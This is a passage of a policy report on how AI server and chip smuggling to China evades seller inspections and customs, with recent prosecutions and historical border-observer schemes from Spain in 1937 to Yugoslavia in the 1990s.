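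TechRadar points out that prosecutors have not explained how the physical inspections worked. The effort put into the stickers suggests that the people who prepared them expected inspectors to count boxes and read labels. The replicas would not have fooled anyone who plugged one in, so the inspectors evidently did not start the machines, or at least not the replicas, and did not read the electronic serial numbers. It is unclear whether they opened any of the boxes.

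If the real servers had all gone, as prosecutors allege, and only replicas remained, an inspector could have found out by opening one box at random and trying to switch the server on. A technician with a power supply could do that in about an hour. Such a small sample would be less reliable if only some of the machines were fake, since an inspector who tests five out of thousands can easily miss a few dozen fakes.

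The manufacturers also had warning that labels were not enough, because the press had reported the weakness more than half a year before the August audit. In late 2024, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to make spot checks on customers in Southeast Asia, reportedly because the Commerce Department had asked it to find out how its chips were reaching China. A person close to Supermicro said that smugglers duplicated serial numbers and put them on other servers when they expected a check, and five smugglers said that Supermicro's checks had not caught them. The news site The Information got these claims from anonymous sources, and Liberal.gr's *Nvidia*, a Greek account, summarises them. All three companies replied that they followed the export rules or required their partners to do so.

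### The warehouse itself

The storage itself was a simpler reason for suspicion than the stickers. AI servers lose value quickly and earn money only when running, so a company that has bought $2.5 billion of them would need a very good reason to keep thousands in boxes in a warehouse.

At $300,000 to $400,000 each, $2.5 billion buys about 6,000 to 8,000 servers. Company-1 would have needed roughly 60 to 85 megawatts to run them, before cooling. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company that the March indictment did not charge. US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space it would need. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running, so a new one of that size would have been big local news.

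An Nvidia spokesperson disagreed, saying that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity and "not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that servers help young companies to raise money and secure data-centre space. Data-centre developers do order equipment before the building is ready, and refusing every buyer without a finished hall would shut out honest newcomers. That is a reason to accept the order, perhaps with a deposit, but not to deliver the servers before there is power to run them. A seller could release the servers in stages as the utility confirms that the buyer has enough power for them, and an honest startup would lose very little.

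The false leases show that someone at Supermicro was asking about capacity. A person with no knowledge of chips could have exposed the leases by calling the landlord, on a telephone number that did not come from the buyer or the sales department, and then visiting the hall.

### How the scheme came out, and where the case stands

What first made investigators suspicious is not public. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites a former law enforcement official who said the case began with the Commerce Department's export enforcement staff and only later went to the FBI. The December inspection may therefore have taken place while the government was already investigating, in which case the officer may not have believed what was in the boxes. Other sources told CBS that Commerce investigators were sending cases to the FBI because Commerce Secretary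 Howard Lutnick and his deputies were obstructing them. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation of interference "completely false".

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His lawyer declined to comment, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Sun's plea is important evidence that the scheme existed, but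 it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did.

Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in March that he was "deeply saddened and shocked", and he presented the company as a victim of the deception. The company cut ties with the three men, Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. In August, the company announced that the investigation had found that its current senior management had not known of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was both a senior vice president and a director while the servers were allegedly going to China.

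Rybicki, an expert, told Fortune (2026) that there were obviously "serious compliance failures" and that the compliance function had not detected the scheme. That seems a little unfair to the compliance staff. If the indictment is right, they stopped shipments and asked for audits, and more powerful people in the company overruled or misled them.

Supermicro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, and paid three government departments about $455,000 in fines and settlements, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). That is about the price of one or two AI servers today. Neither Liaw nor the other founders faced charges then.

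### Three dozen people and a new compliance chief

About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team, according to the New York Times examination. The Times also estimated, partly from job listings and LinkedIn profiles, that Nvidia had spent more on lobbying in Washington since 2022 than on expanding this team.

Nvidia's compliance headcount is a better guide to how many people can review inspection results than to how many inspections the company can make, because sales staff and technicians join the visits and the server makers do much of the vetting. Someone in compliance has to notice that an inspection report has no power figure, or that a trading company has declared itself an end user. With 36 people covering worldwide sales of more than $90 billion a quarter, compliance will often accept an email that says "complete" without checking further.

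Nvidia announced changes on 30 November 2026, after the Times asked about its oversight. It is creating a chief compliance officer position and has added a vice-president to lead a new national security team. It will require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. The company also said it would continue post-shipment verifications at customers' sites. It had already formed a board committee on national security and export controls, and has reportedly blocked shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

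The reporting line of the new compliance chief has attracted criticism. Nvidia first said the compliance chief would report to a committee of the board, as Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* notes, then changed this to the board and the chief executive, Jensen Huang. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*, Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, says that reporting to both is normal and that what matters is which of them can hire and fire the compliance chief and set the pay. This is the right issue to focus on after the Supermicro case, in which an executive could allegedly get a hold lifted.

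The software and the board committee may well help, but neither would have changed what happened at Chief Telecom, where a manager sent headquarters the wrong conclusion even though the inspectors had visited the correct building.

### How far to trust a seller's inspector

Unlike BIS, which makes nearly all its checks after delivery, Nvidia and its partners are supposed to inspect the site of every large order before shipping anything. They don't need a foreign ministry's consent, because the buyer has to accept the visit to get the goods. They also keep some leverage after delivery. Huang told members of Congress in May 2025 that no one would risk smuggling because they would lose access to Nvidia's parts and repairs. A repair technician may visit a data centre several times a year and can read serial numbers while there. Any government would need hundreds more officers to match this reach.

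The staff's technical knowledge is just as valuable, in principle. Any competent server technician could have worked out that Chief Telecom lacked the power for 130 machines, or recognized a replica. Yet in both cases the scheme got past people who should have had this knowledge or could have called on it.

The obvious explanation is the conflict of interest. The Flying Tiger order was worth about $70 million, at about $540,000 a server. A salesperson who failed the site would have lost that sale at once, while passing it carried only a remote risk. Even without a bribe, this would tempt an honest employee not to ask an awkward question. Experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that it matters who pays them.

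At the time of the 2024 spot checks, Nvidia said that diversion was a burden on its business, not a benefit. That may be true over ten years, if smuggling leads Congress to restrict sales further, but it is hardly true over a single quarter, and the staff who visit buyers probably have quarterly targets.

But the conflict of interest only partly explains these two cases. The central allegation in Keelung is that some employees knew the truth and hid it, in one instance for a share of the profits, and government officers take bribes too. The Commerce officer who visited the warehouse in December 2025 earned no commission, but saw the same replicas with the same stickers. An inspector from outside the company would not have exposed those replicas without switching some of them on.

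*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, states its conclusion in its title. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, puts more of the blame on the government. He told the Times that Nvidia made its best efforts in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators have to say exactly what they want. Both views can be right. BIS could require sellers to switch on a random sample of servers and to obtain the power contract from the utility or the landlord. A cheating seller would then have to forge readings, which is harder and more clearly criminal than failing to ask.

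It seems best to let the sellers keep doing the visits, since nobody else has the staff, but to have somebody with no part in the sale judge the results. The sellers' technicians would read the machines and the meters. The independent reviewer would choose which machines to test, receive the raw figures directly, and have the power to stop the shipment. In the Keelung case, the reviewer could have compared Chief Telecom's available kilowatts with Chang's email.

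## Customs and port officers

Customs officers, like those who stopped the last 56 servers in the Keelung case, can open a box without the buyer's permission. But export controls are a small part of their job, and most of what they know about a shipment comes from the exporter.

### From declaration to detention

In the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files a declaration in the Automated Export System, which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs. The law requires a declaration for goods worth $2,500 or more and for anything that needs an export licence. The declaration lists the value, weight, exporter, consignee and destination. It also has a tariff code, which identifies the kind of product, and a field for the export control classification, which determines whether the product needs a licence. The exporter chooses the code and the classification. For air freight,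 the exporter or forwarder can file as late as two hours before departure.

Software and analysts then pick out the risky shipments. Sabatino (2026), a senior CBP official, told Congress that CBP combines advance shipping data with intelligence and runs them through its Automated Targeting System, so that officers can choose which incoming cargo to inspect before it arrives. CBP also scores exports for risk, but it has much less time when a declaration arrives two hours before the flight.

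An officer who has doubts about a shipment can hold it and ask for the invoice, the licence or a product data sheet, which takes little effort. The officer can then scan the box with X-rays or gamma rays to see roughly what is inside without unpacking it. Officers open the box after that, because doing so takes staff and space and can delay an honest trader by days. If the goods look controlled, CBP or BIS can detain them while agents find out whether a licence exists, and then release, return or seize them.

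### How many boxes officers examine

CBP's large scanners examined more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal 2025, according to Sabatino. Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026) reports a GAO official's testimony that CBP scanned only 27% of commercial vehicles at US border crossings in 2024, up from 16% in 2020, and 8% of passenger vehicles, up from 2%. The Congressional Budget Office put the share for sea containers entering the country at about 5% in 2016. The UN's drugs office, which trains port officers, has long said that customs services screen less than 2% of containers worldwide.

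Officers open far fewer boxes than they scan. These US figures also cover only imports, and CBP does not seem to publish a comparable rate for exports.

CBP's own standard is to inspect 100% of high-risk commercial vehicles and containers, but GAO found that it has not clearly defined "high risk". A crate of accelerators leaving for Kuala Lumpur may not count. A scan would not necessarily help either, because officers are trained to look for anomalies. Sabatino's examples of what scanners found in 2025 include 110,000 pounds of narcotics, about $2.2 million in cash and 66 hidden passengers. An image of computers is not an anomaly if the declaration describes the goods as computers.

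### What makes a server hard or easy to spot

AI servers normally travel under tariff heading 8471, which also covers laptops and office computers. Boards and cards usually go under a code for computer parts. Neither code distinguishes an H200 from equipment that is free of export controls. The servers also tend to go by air, since a month at sea is expensive for hardware that loses value quickly, and a cargo terminal may hold them for only a few hours.

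Free zones are another difficulty. In these areas, often next to a port or airport, goods can be stored or transferred between planes without formally entering the country. Officers usually keep the power to search there, but nobody has to file an import declaration or pay duty, so officers have less information for deciding which boxes to search.

On the other hand, few products combine this much weight with this much value, and only a handful of companies make them.

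| Clue | What an officer can learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | A packed eight-chip server weighs about 170 kg, far more than most computers | Loose modules and cards have no distinctive weight |
| Value | A server is worth roughly $1,800 to $2,400 per kilogram, many times more than chargers or cables | The exporter can declare a false value, and phones are worth as much |
| Labels | Maker, model and serial number | Stickers are easy to replace |
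| Consignee | A freight depot or a new trading company is unlikely to be the end user | Forwarders appear on honest declarations too |

The clues are most useful together. Someone who declares accelerators as adapters must either state the real price, which is far too high for an adapter, or invent one that will not match the invoice and the payment.

None of this helps if the declaration is accurate but covers only the first leg of the journey. In October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment describes an order for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, and exports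 there did not require a licence at the time. Prosecutors allege that forwarding companies then sent the servers on to China. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment.

An officer in Los Angeles who opened all 27 boxes would have found 27 servers, as declared. The alleged lie was about the end user. Such a shipment to Malaysia would now normally need a licence, which the officer could at least ask to see.

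### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the export and attempted export of at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company. The Wire China reported that both have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston.

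AI chips have left the United States under at least two descriptions. Hsu's first shipment, part of a $10.8 million sale, went to Singapore in November 2024 as "Computer Servers" and then on to Hong Kong, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta. In the case against Gong, O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), an affidavit by a BIS special agent, alleges that workers hired by Gong covered Nvidia's labels with "SANDKYAN" labels, a brand that does not appear to exist, and that the export papers described the goods as adapters.

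The agents were already investigating the network, for reasons not given in the affidavit, when they interviewed a representative of a warehouse and logistics company on 10 May 2025. The company's orders listed only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets. But the representative had once watched the supposed engineers at work, seen that the goods were marked "Nvidia", and taken photographs. The representative told the agents that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way.

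An undercover agent went there two days later and watched two men changing labels, one of whom told him the relabeling was for "export purposes". BIS detained the goods the next day. Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the affidavit against Yuan, values them at about $30.3 million. If all 40 pallets had arrived, each would be worth roughly $750,000, and a pallet of real adapters would be worth a small fraction of that.

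Existing export records showed that since 12 March a shipping company in New York had been declaring "adapter" goods as needing no licence and leaving the control classification blank. A blank field is weak evidence, because an honest exporter of real adapters can also leave it blank. The ultimate destination was an air freight facility near Toronto airport, which is an unusual end user for any goods. The exporter's address in Colorado was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company, and agents found no valid bank account for it.

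According to the affidavits, agents made these checks in May, when they already knew about the warehouse. By then the filings had been going on for two months. An analyst could have searched for the brand name and looked up the Toronto address in ten minutes, but would first have needed a reason to single out these declarations.

The buyers checked the goods more thoroughly. Fox alleges that they believed the undercover agent had stolen the goods and agreed to pay him $1 million to get them back. Before paying, they sent six people with an inventory, who opened every box and counted the contents. BIS detained the goods again the next morning, when three trucks arrived to collect them.

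Customs officers could have questioned Hao Global fairly easily from its paperwork. KEDT (2025) reported that prosecutors called it a shell company with virtually no assets. According to FDD (2026), President Trump ordered CBP in June 2026 to tighten the eligibility and disclosure rules for importers, partly to address shell companies and transshipment. A similar rule for exporters would have been more useful in this case. CBP could refuse a declaration for millions of dollars of electronics from a company that cannot show a bank account and a place of business.

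### Customs along the route to China

Once the goods are abroad, another government's officers decide whether to open a box. Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong all control strategic goods, but their lists largely follow international agreements, which do not include the American thresholds for AI chips. A shipment that breaks US law may therefore be legal under local law.

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin needs a permit. The ministry relied on a "catch-all" clause, which requires traders to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that unlisted goods will be misused. That is much more time than the two hours an American officer may get. But a trader who is prepared to lie to Nvidia will probably not report itself to the ministry, so the rule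 mainly gives customs officers a legal reason to stop the goods once something else has made them suspicious.

**Singapore** can require permits for strategic goods in transit as well as for exports. It has said that it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account. In February 2025, its police and customs service raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about where the servers would go. Prosecutors could charge fraud without relying on American export controls because deceiving a supplier is a crime under Singapore law.

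Many of the chips sold to customers in Singapore never enter the country. A Singaporean minister told parliament that customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for close to a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, but physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1%. Singapore's officers can't inspect a shipment that flies directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, but they can get the records of the company that paid for it.

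**Hong Kong** also licenses strategic goods, but its government says it enforces only UN sanctions, not unilateral ones. Traders can file the ordinary import or export declaration up to 14 days after the goods have moved, when a server could already be running in Shenzhen. Customs officers do receive notice of lorry cargo at least half an hour before it reaches the land border, and they regularly catch undeclared electronics on the way to the mainland. But they are looking for missing declarations, so a properly declared server would give them no reason to enforce US controls.

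**China** has its own reasons to block imports of some Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Beijing had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to check semiconductor shipments. They looked for chips that Nvidia had designed for China, which the government had told companies to stop buying, and later for more advanced smuggled chips. Before then, officers had seldom blocked advanced chips if the importer paid the duty. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs had told its agents not to let in the H200, though Beijing reportedly approved some purchases later that month.

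Chinese officers may therefore have been the best placed, for a while, to catch smuggled accelerators. They see the last leg of the shipment, when a false destination no longer hides where the chips are going. But Beijing is protecting its own chip industry and can end the campaign whenever Chinese companies need more computing power. It also has no reason to tell BIS what its officers find.

### Connecting one port with the next

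The United States already posts customs officers in foreign ports, but to screen imports rather than exports. Under the Container Security Initiative, which began in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, teams in about 60 ports look for dangerous containers bound for America. A team may include officers who review shipping data, an intelligence analyst and a criminal investigator. The host country's customs service scans or opens suspicious containers at the team's request.

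GAO reported in 2005 that the teams had not reviewed about 35% of the containers they were supposed to screen, partly because some ports had too few staff. The hosts had not inspected 28% of the containers that the teams referred to them. They refused only about 1% of referrals, and most of the other missed inspections had practical causes, such as the container already being on the ship. CBP later moved much of the data work to the United States, where staff are cheaper and can cover several ports. In 2013, GAO found that the programme was absent from about half of the foreign ports that CBP considered high-risk, while about a fifth of the ports where it operated were lower-risk. Offices seem to stay where they were opened even when the risk shifts to other ports.

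These teams would not see many AI servers, which mostly travel by air and away from the United States. But the arrangement could work at a cargo airport in Malaysia or Thailand, and foreign customs officers gave similar help to Yugoslavia's neighbours under the sanctions of the 1990s. The low rate of refusals is encouraging, but it may not hold for AI servers, because every port wants to keep bombs off ships, while a host might lose business by stopping servers.

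Customs services can also exchange records. The United States has mutual assistance agreements with dozens of countries that let one service request documents from another. Investigators mostly use these agreements once they have a suspect. To catch a diversion in time, the services would have to compare records routinely. If 27 servers of 170 kilograms each fly from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and 27 pieces with nearly the same total weight leave for China a week later, a simple program could match the shipments by count and weight without identifying the goods.

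US law is an obstacle because it keeps export declarations confidential unless the Commerce Department decides that disclosure is in the national interest. Splitting or repacking the shipment would also defeat the simplest version of the match. Still, the Lui indictment suggests that officials in the receiving country can have a lot of information that goes unused. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to prosecutors, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 servers had gone to China.

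### Hired inspectors and displaced shipments

From 1985 to 2000, 50 developing countries hired private companies to do checks that their own customs officers could not or would not do. The inspectors, mostly from a few European firms, visited the exporter or the port before the goods left the country of origin, checked the quantity, value and tariff code, and reported to the importing government. Many programmes also required a tamper-resistant seal on the container. The importing country's customs officers still collected the duty, but an honest superior could compare the amount collected with the inspectors' reports.

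In *Integrity for Hire*, Yang (2008) measured the results across countries. Duty collections rose by 15 to 30% in the first five years of a programme, and the gain was 2.6 times the cost. Other tax revenue did not change appreciably, so a general reform or an economic boom is less likely to explain the rise. The estimates held up when Yang compared only periods with the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs. Importers understated values less often and misreported fewer product types.

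Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, however, estimate in *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* that the inspections reduced fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and had no significant effect in Indonesia. Inspections can produce an average gain across countries and still fail in some of them, particularly where nobody acts on the reports.

The inspectors usually charged about 1% of the value of the goods. At that rate, inspecting a $300,000 server would cost $3,000, which the buyer would hardly notice. An inspector at the assembly plant could confirm what was in each box, seal it, and send the details to customs at the destination. The difficulty is that the government receiving the report may have little incentive to act on it. In the countries Yang studied, that government stood to collect more duty, but Malaysia earns nothing by finding that a server has gone to China and may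 lose business at its airport.

Yang's other study, *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008), shows the risk of inspecting only some imports. Between November 1989 and February 1992, the Philippines required inspection only for imports from nine Asian countries, and at first exempted shipments declared at less than $5,000. Importers split their shipments or understated their value to qualify for the exemption. In 1990, the government lowered the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. Yang compared what happened to imports from the nine countries with what happened to imports from everywhere else.

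Importers used small shipments to avoid duty less often, but they moved goods worth 2.7% of all imports from the nine countries into duty-exempt export processing zones. Yang could not reject the possibility that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. This does not show that the reform achieved nothing, but a count of small shipments would have made it look much more successful than it was.

Yang uses a simple model to explain when importers switch. Suppose a company imports an amount *M*, faces a tariff rate *t* and smuggles a share *s*. It saves *tMs* in duty but pays a fixed cost *F* to set up the method, such as for a front company. It also bears a cost *cs²*, which grows faster than the share because large-scale smuggling is harder to hide. Its net benefit is *tMs − cs² − F*. The most profitable share is *tM/2c*, which leaves a benefit of *(tM)²/4c − F*.

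Stricter inspection of the first method raises its *c*. The company switches to a second method if

*(tM)²/4 × (1/c₂ − 1/c₁) > F₂ − F₁*.

The company switches to the second smuggling method when its gain from easier smuggling exceeds the extra set-up cost. Doubling the duty at stake quadruples that gain, so the most profitable trades are the most likely to move. The Philippine data fit this, since more of the goods with high tariffs and large import volumes moved. The company may even smuggle more than before, if the second method was always cheaper to run and only the set-up cost had kept the company from using it.

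People who smuggle AI servers profit from the premium that Chinese buyers pay, rather than from avoiding a tariff. Setting up a new company with a bank account, a rented desk and a willing forwarder might cost tens of thousands of dollars, and one server could cover that at the proceeds alleged in the Keelung case. Besides routes through Malaysia and Singapore, prosecutors have described alternatives through Thailand, Indonesia and Japan. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which a fake property company allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

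Nobody seems to have measured whether stricter checks in one of these countries push servers into another. The Keelung servers allegedly went through Indonesia and Japan after Malaysia had introduced its permit, but that is one scheme, and its organisers may have had other reasons for choosing that route. Trade statistics would provide good evidence of displacement if they showed server imports falling in Malaysia after a new rule and rising in a neighbour that had built no new data centres.

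The Philippine programme covered less than half of the country's imports during those years, whereas most such programmes are reported to cover 80 to 90%. Yang thinks the low coverage is why importers there found it so easy to switch. The American licence requirement of November 2026 for five countries has the same weakness, so BIS should watch server shipments to their neighbours from the first month.

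Within a port, officers can make switching harder by being unpredictable. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, a field study of a ban on selling an endangered fish, found that random visits to vendors reduced illegal sales much more than scheduled ones. More frequent visits backfired, because the vendors learned the inspectors' habits faster and hid the fish better. A forwarder who sends a shipment every week can likewise learn which declarations lead to a hold. Customs services should therefore open a few boxes at random, including some from exporters with a clean record, and keep changing the rules for choosing the rest.

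## Multinational observers at borders and ports, 1937 to 2003

A customs service answers to one government and usually sees only one leg of a shipment's journey. To address this, groups of governments posted foreign observers where controlled goods might cross a border at least four times between 1937 and 2003. They monitored Spain during its civil war, Korea after the armistice, Yugoslavia under the sanctions of the 1990s, and Iraq under the Oil-for-Food Programme. The goods were weapons, fuel and crude oil, but the observers faced two problems that also arise with AI hardware, false destinations and unwatched routes. Historians and official inquiries have since worked out much of what the observers missed.

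### Spain, 1937: observers on ships, with exceptions

The Spanish Civil War began in July 1936, and within weeks 27 European governments had promised not to send arms to either side. They included Germany and Italy, which kept arming General Franco's rebels, and the Soviet Union, which began arming the Republican government that autumn. A Non-Intervention Committee in London was responsible for holding them to their promises.

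At first the committee had no observers and relied on its members to report each other. Under its rules of September 1936, reprinted in *Dokumente zur Politik der Nichteinmischung in Spanien* (Merkatz, 1938), it would consider a complaint only from a member government, and the chairman would then ask the accused government for an explanation. Spain was not a member, so a Spanish docker who had seen crates of rifles would have had to persuade a foreign government to complain.

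In March 1937 the committee adopted a much more ambitious observation scheme. *Supervision Measures*, in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, gives the planned numbers: about 550 observers for ships, 130 for the French frontier, 130 for the Portuguese frontier and five for Gibraltar. The total was roughly 815 people; by comparison, BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in 2025. The observers on the Portuguese frontier were all British and worked outside the general scheme, because Portugal would not accept an international team. According to Papers Past's *Non-Intervention Guard*, some observers on the French frontier stood at road and railway crossings and others moved around, working with the local authorities.

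Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, explained the system for ships to parliament in Hansard's *HC Deb 28 April 1937 vol 323 cc351-2W* (1937). Every merchant ship of a European power bound for Spain had to call first at a control port outside the country. One or two observers came on board, watched the crew unload in the Spanish port, and reported to an international board, but they could not seize anything. British, French, German and Italian warships patrolled the coast to see which ships had skipped the control port, but they had no right to search the cargo.

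Hansard records that the board that received the reports included diplomats from Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, so the governments that were breaking the agreement helped to run the inspections.

The rules also had large gaps, since they did not cover aircraft, Spanish ships or ships from outside Europe. In July 1937, a member of parliament asked whether anybody had found poison gas on board the *Marques de Comillas*, which had arrived in Cadiz in May. According to Hansard, the government replied that the ship was Spanish and therefore exempt, and that it understood the board had no reports of its movements. German ships carrying arms sometimes flew the flag of Panama, which also exempted them. The scheme also started late. Historians estimate that more than 70,000 Italians fought for Franco, and most had arrived before the first observer boarded a ship.

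The naval patrol lasted only about two months in its full form. Germany and Italy patrolled much of the coast held by the Republic. They had every reason to report Soviet deliveries there, but the Republic saw them as enemies, and their warships had no neutral observers on board. On 29 May, Republican aircraft bombed the German cruiser *Deutschland*, killing 31 sailors, and Germany and Italy suspended their patrols. They returned in June, then left again after Germany alleged a submarine attack on another cruiser and failed to get a joint naval demonstration in response. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Spanish War* (1937) noted that both countries kept their delegates on the committee and their warships in Spanish waters.

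Britain and France offered to patrol the whole coast and to carry neutral observers on their ships. Germany and Italy objected that this would upset the balance between the two sides. They also said they would advise their citizens working as observers to resign, according to Papers Past's *Conflict in Spain*. By mid-July, Portugal and France had suspended observation on their land frontiers.

The board's chairman, the Dutch admiral van Dulm, and its secretary, Francis Hemming, assessed the scheme in a report that the committee had circulated by 26 August (Manawatu Standard, *Observation Scheme*, 1937). The committee concluded that the naval patrol was not worth its cost and that observers in Spanish ports would be more useful. The Spectator (1937) had already written of the patrol's "almost unbelievable boredom" and "relative futility". Britain and France ended the patrol in September.

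The scheme failed as verification, but its members may have judged it differently. Padelford's *The International Non-Intervention Agreement and the Spanish Civil War* explains that the main purpose of non-intervention was to stop the war from spreading to the rest of Europe. A government that mostly wanted to avoid a confrontation with Germany had little use for proof that Germany was breaking the agreement.

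### Korea, 1953 to 1956: two votes against two

The Korean armistice of July 1953 was meant to freeze the weapons on both sides. Each side could bring in an aircraft or tank only to replace one it had lost or worn out, and only through five named ports of entry in its half of the country.

A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission checked this. The American-led UN Command had nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China had nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission started with 20 inspection teams, normally of four officers, two from each camp. Ten teams lived at the ports of entry, and the other ten were in reserve to investigate violations elsewhere.

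The teams relied on their hosts for transport, escorts and notice of arriving shipments. They could see a good deal in the South, where most military supplies came by sea or air through large ports where the Americans kept detailed records. In the North, supplies could come overland from China, and a train could cross the border where there was no team. The Swiss and Swedish members complained that they saw only what the northern authorities chose to declare.

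The Swiss and Swedish inspectors needed the agreement of their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues to look further, and were usually refused. The commission had four members and no way of breaking a tie. In the spring of 1954, the two camps sent the armistice authorities contradictory accounts of the same inspections. The Poles and Czechoslovaks accused the Americans of violations, while the Swiss and Swedes defended the American record and described the controls in the North as inadequate.

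Some of the best information came from outside the commission. In September 1953, a North Korean pilot, No Kum-sok, defected in his MiG-15 and told the Americans that the North was bringing in aircraft in breach of the armistice. The UN Command later claimed that hundreds of combat aircraft had arrived. None of the resident teams had established this, even though a crated aircraft is much larger than an AI server.

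The UN Command made the teams leave the South in June 1956, citing the North's violations and obstruction, and the teams in the North also withdrew. A year later, the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe the limits on new weapons. Another reason was that the United States wanted to modernise its forces in Korea, and it brought in nuclear weapons in 1958. South Korea's government had also been hostile to the teams from the start, partly because it regarded the Poles and Czechoslovaks as spies.

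The even split probably made the commission acceptable to both sides, and it protected each side from a hostile majority. But it should not have prevented inspectors from recording what they saw. A better rule would have allowed any two officers to inspect a site and publish their findings, along with any dissent from the other two. A tie would then have affected only the official conclusion.

### Yugoslavia, 1992 to 1996: checking papers at their source

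In May 1992, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Serbia and Montenegro, which then made up the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. The neighbouring countries had to enforce the ban, and they asked for help. Several were poor, emerging from communism and dependent on Yugoslav trade.

Other governments sent customs officers to the neighbouring countries in Sanctions Assistance Missions. The first three missions started in October 1992, in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. They later expanded to Albania, Croatia, Ukraine and Macedonia, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. At their peak, the missions had roughly 200 officers, who worked at border posts alongside the local customs service. The officers could recommend that the local service stop a lorry but could not stop one themselves. The people who had run the operation assessed it at a conference in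 Copenhagen, and Somavia (1996), *Letter dated 24 September 1996 from the Chairman*, forwarded the conference report to the Security Council.

The European Commission supported them by running a communications centre in Brussels called SAMCOMM. By March 1995 the centre had 26 staff, ten from the Commission and 16 from nine countries.

Suppose a Romanian customs officer stops a tank wagon of diesel whose papers name a buyer in Bosnia. The foreign officer at the post sends the details to SAMCOMM in Brussels, which asks the customs service whose stamp is on the papers whether it issued them. SAMCOMM may also ask the destination country whether it knows the buyer. If either answer is no, the Romanian officer can hold the diesel. SAMCOMM also followed up suspected violations and reported on them to the UN's sanctions committee.

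This required fast communication between countries whose telephone lines were often poor. CORDIS's *Information technology IT support to the sanctions assistance mission communication centre*, a notice seeking contractors, mentions a shared database and a satellite network for messages. It also lists a need for people who could travel at short notice to maintain the equipment in the missions. An officer at a remote crossing could therefore get an answer while the goods were still there, if the foreign customs service replied promptly.

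The Security Council also closed some of the legal gaps that had weakened the Spanish scheme. From November 1992, a ship counted as Yugoslav if a Yugoslav person or company held a controlling interest in it, whatever its flag. BIS follows the same logic when it asks where a chip buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Council banned the transshipment of fuel and certain other products through Yugoslavia without special permission, because goods in transit could too easily stay there.

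The Western European Union, a defence organisation, also put eight patrol boats on the Danube with police and customs officers, who made about 6,750 inspections and found some 420 violations. In the Adriatic, NATO and Western European Union warships challenged about 74,000 ships, inspected nearly 6,000 at sea and sent more than 1,400 to port for closer inspection. From September 1994, international civilians worked alongside Yugoslav customs officers on the border with Bosnia, after Belgrade promised to let only humanitarian goods through to the Bosnian Serbs. The civilians could look inside vehicles they suspected.

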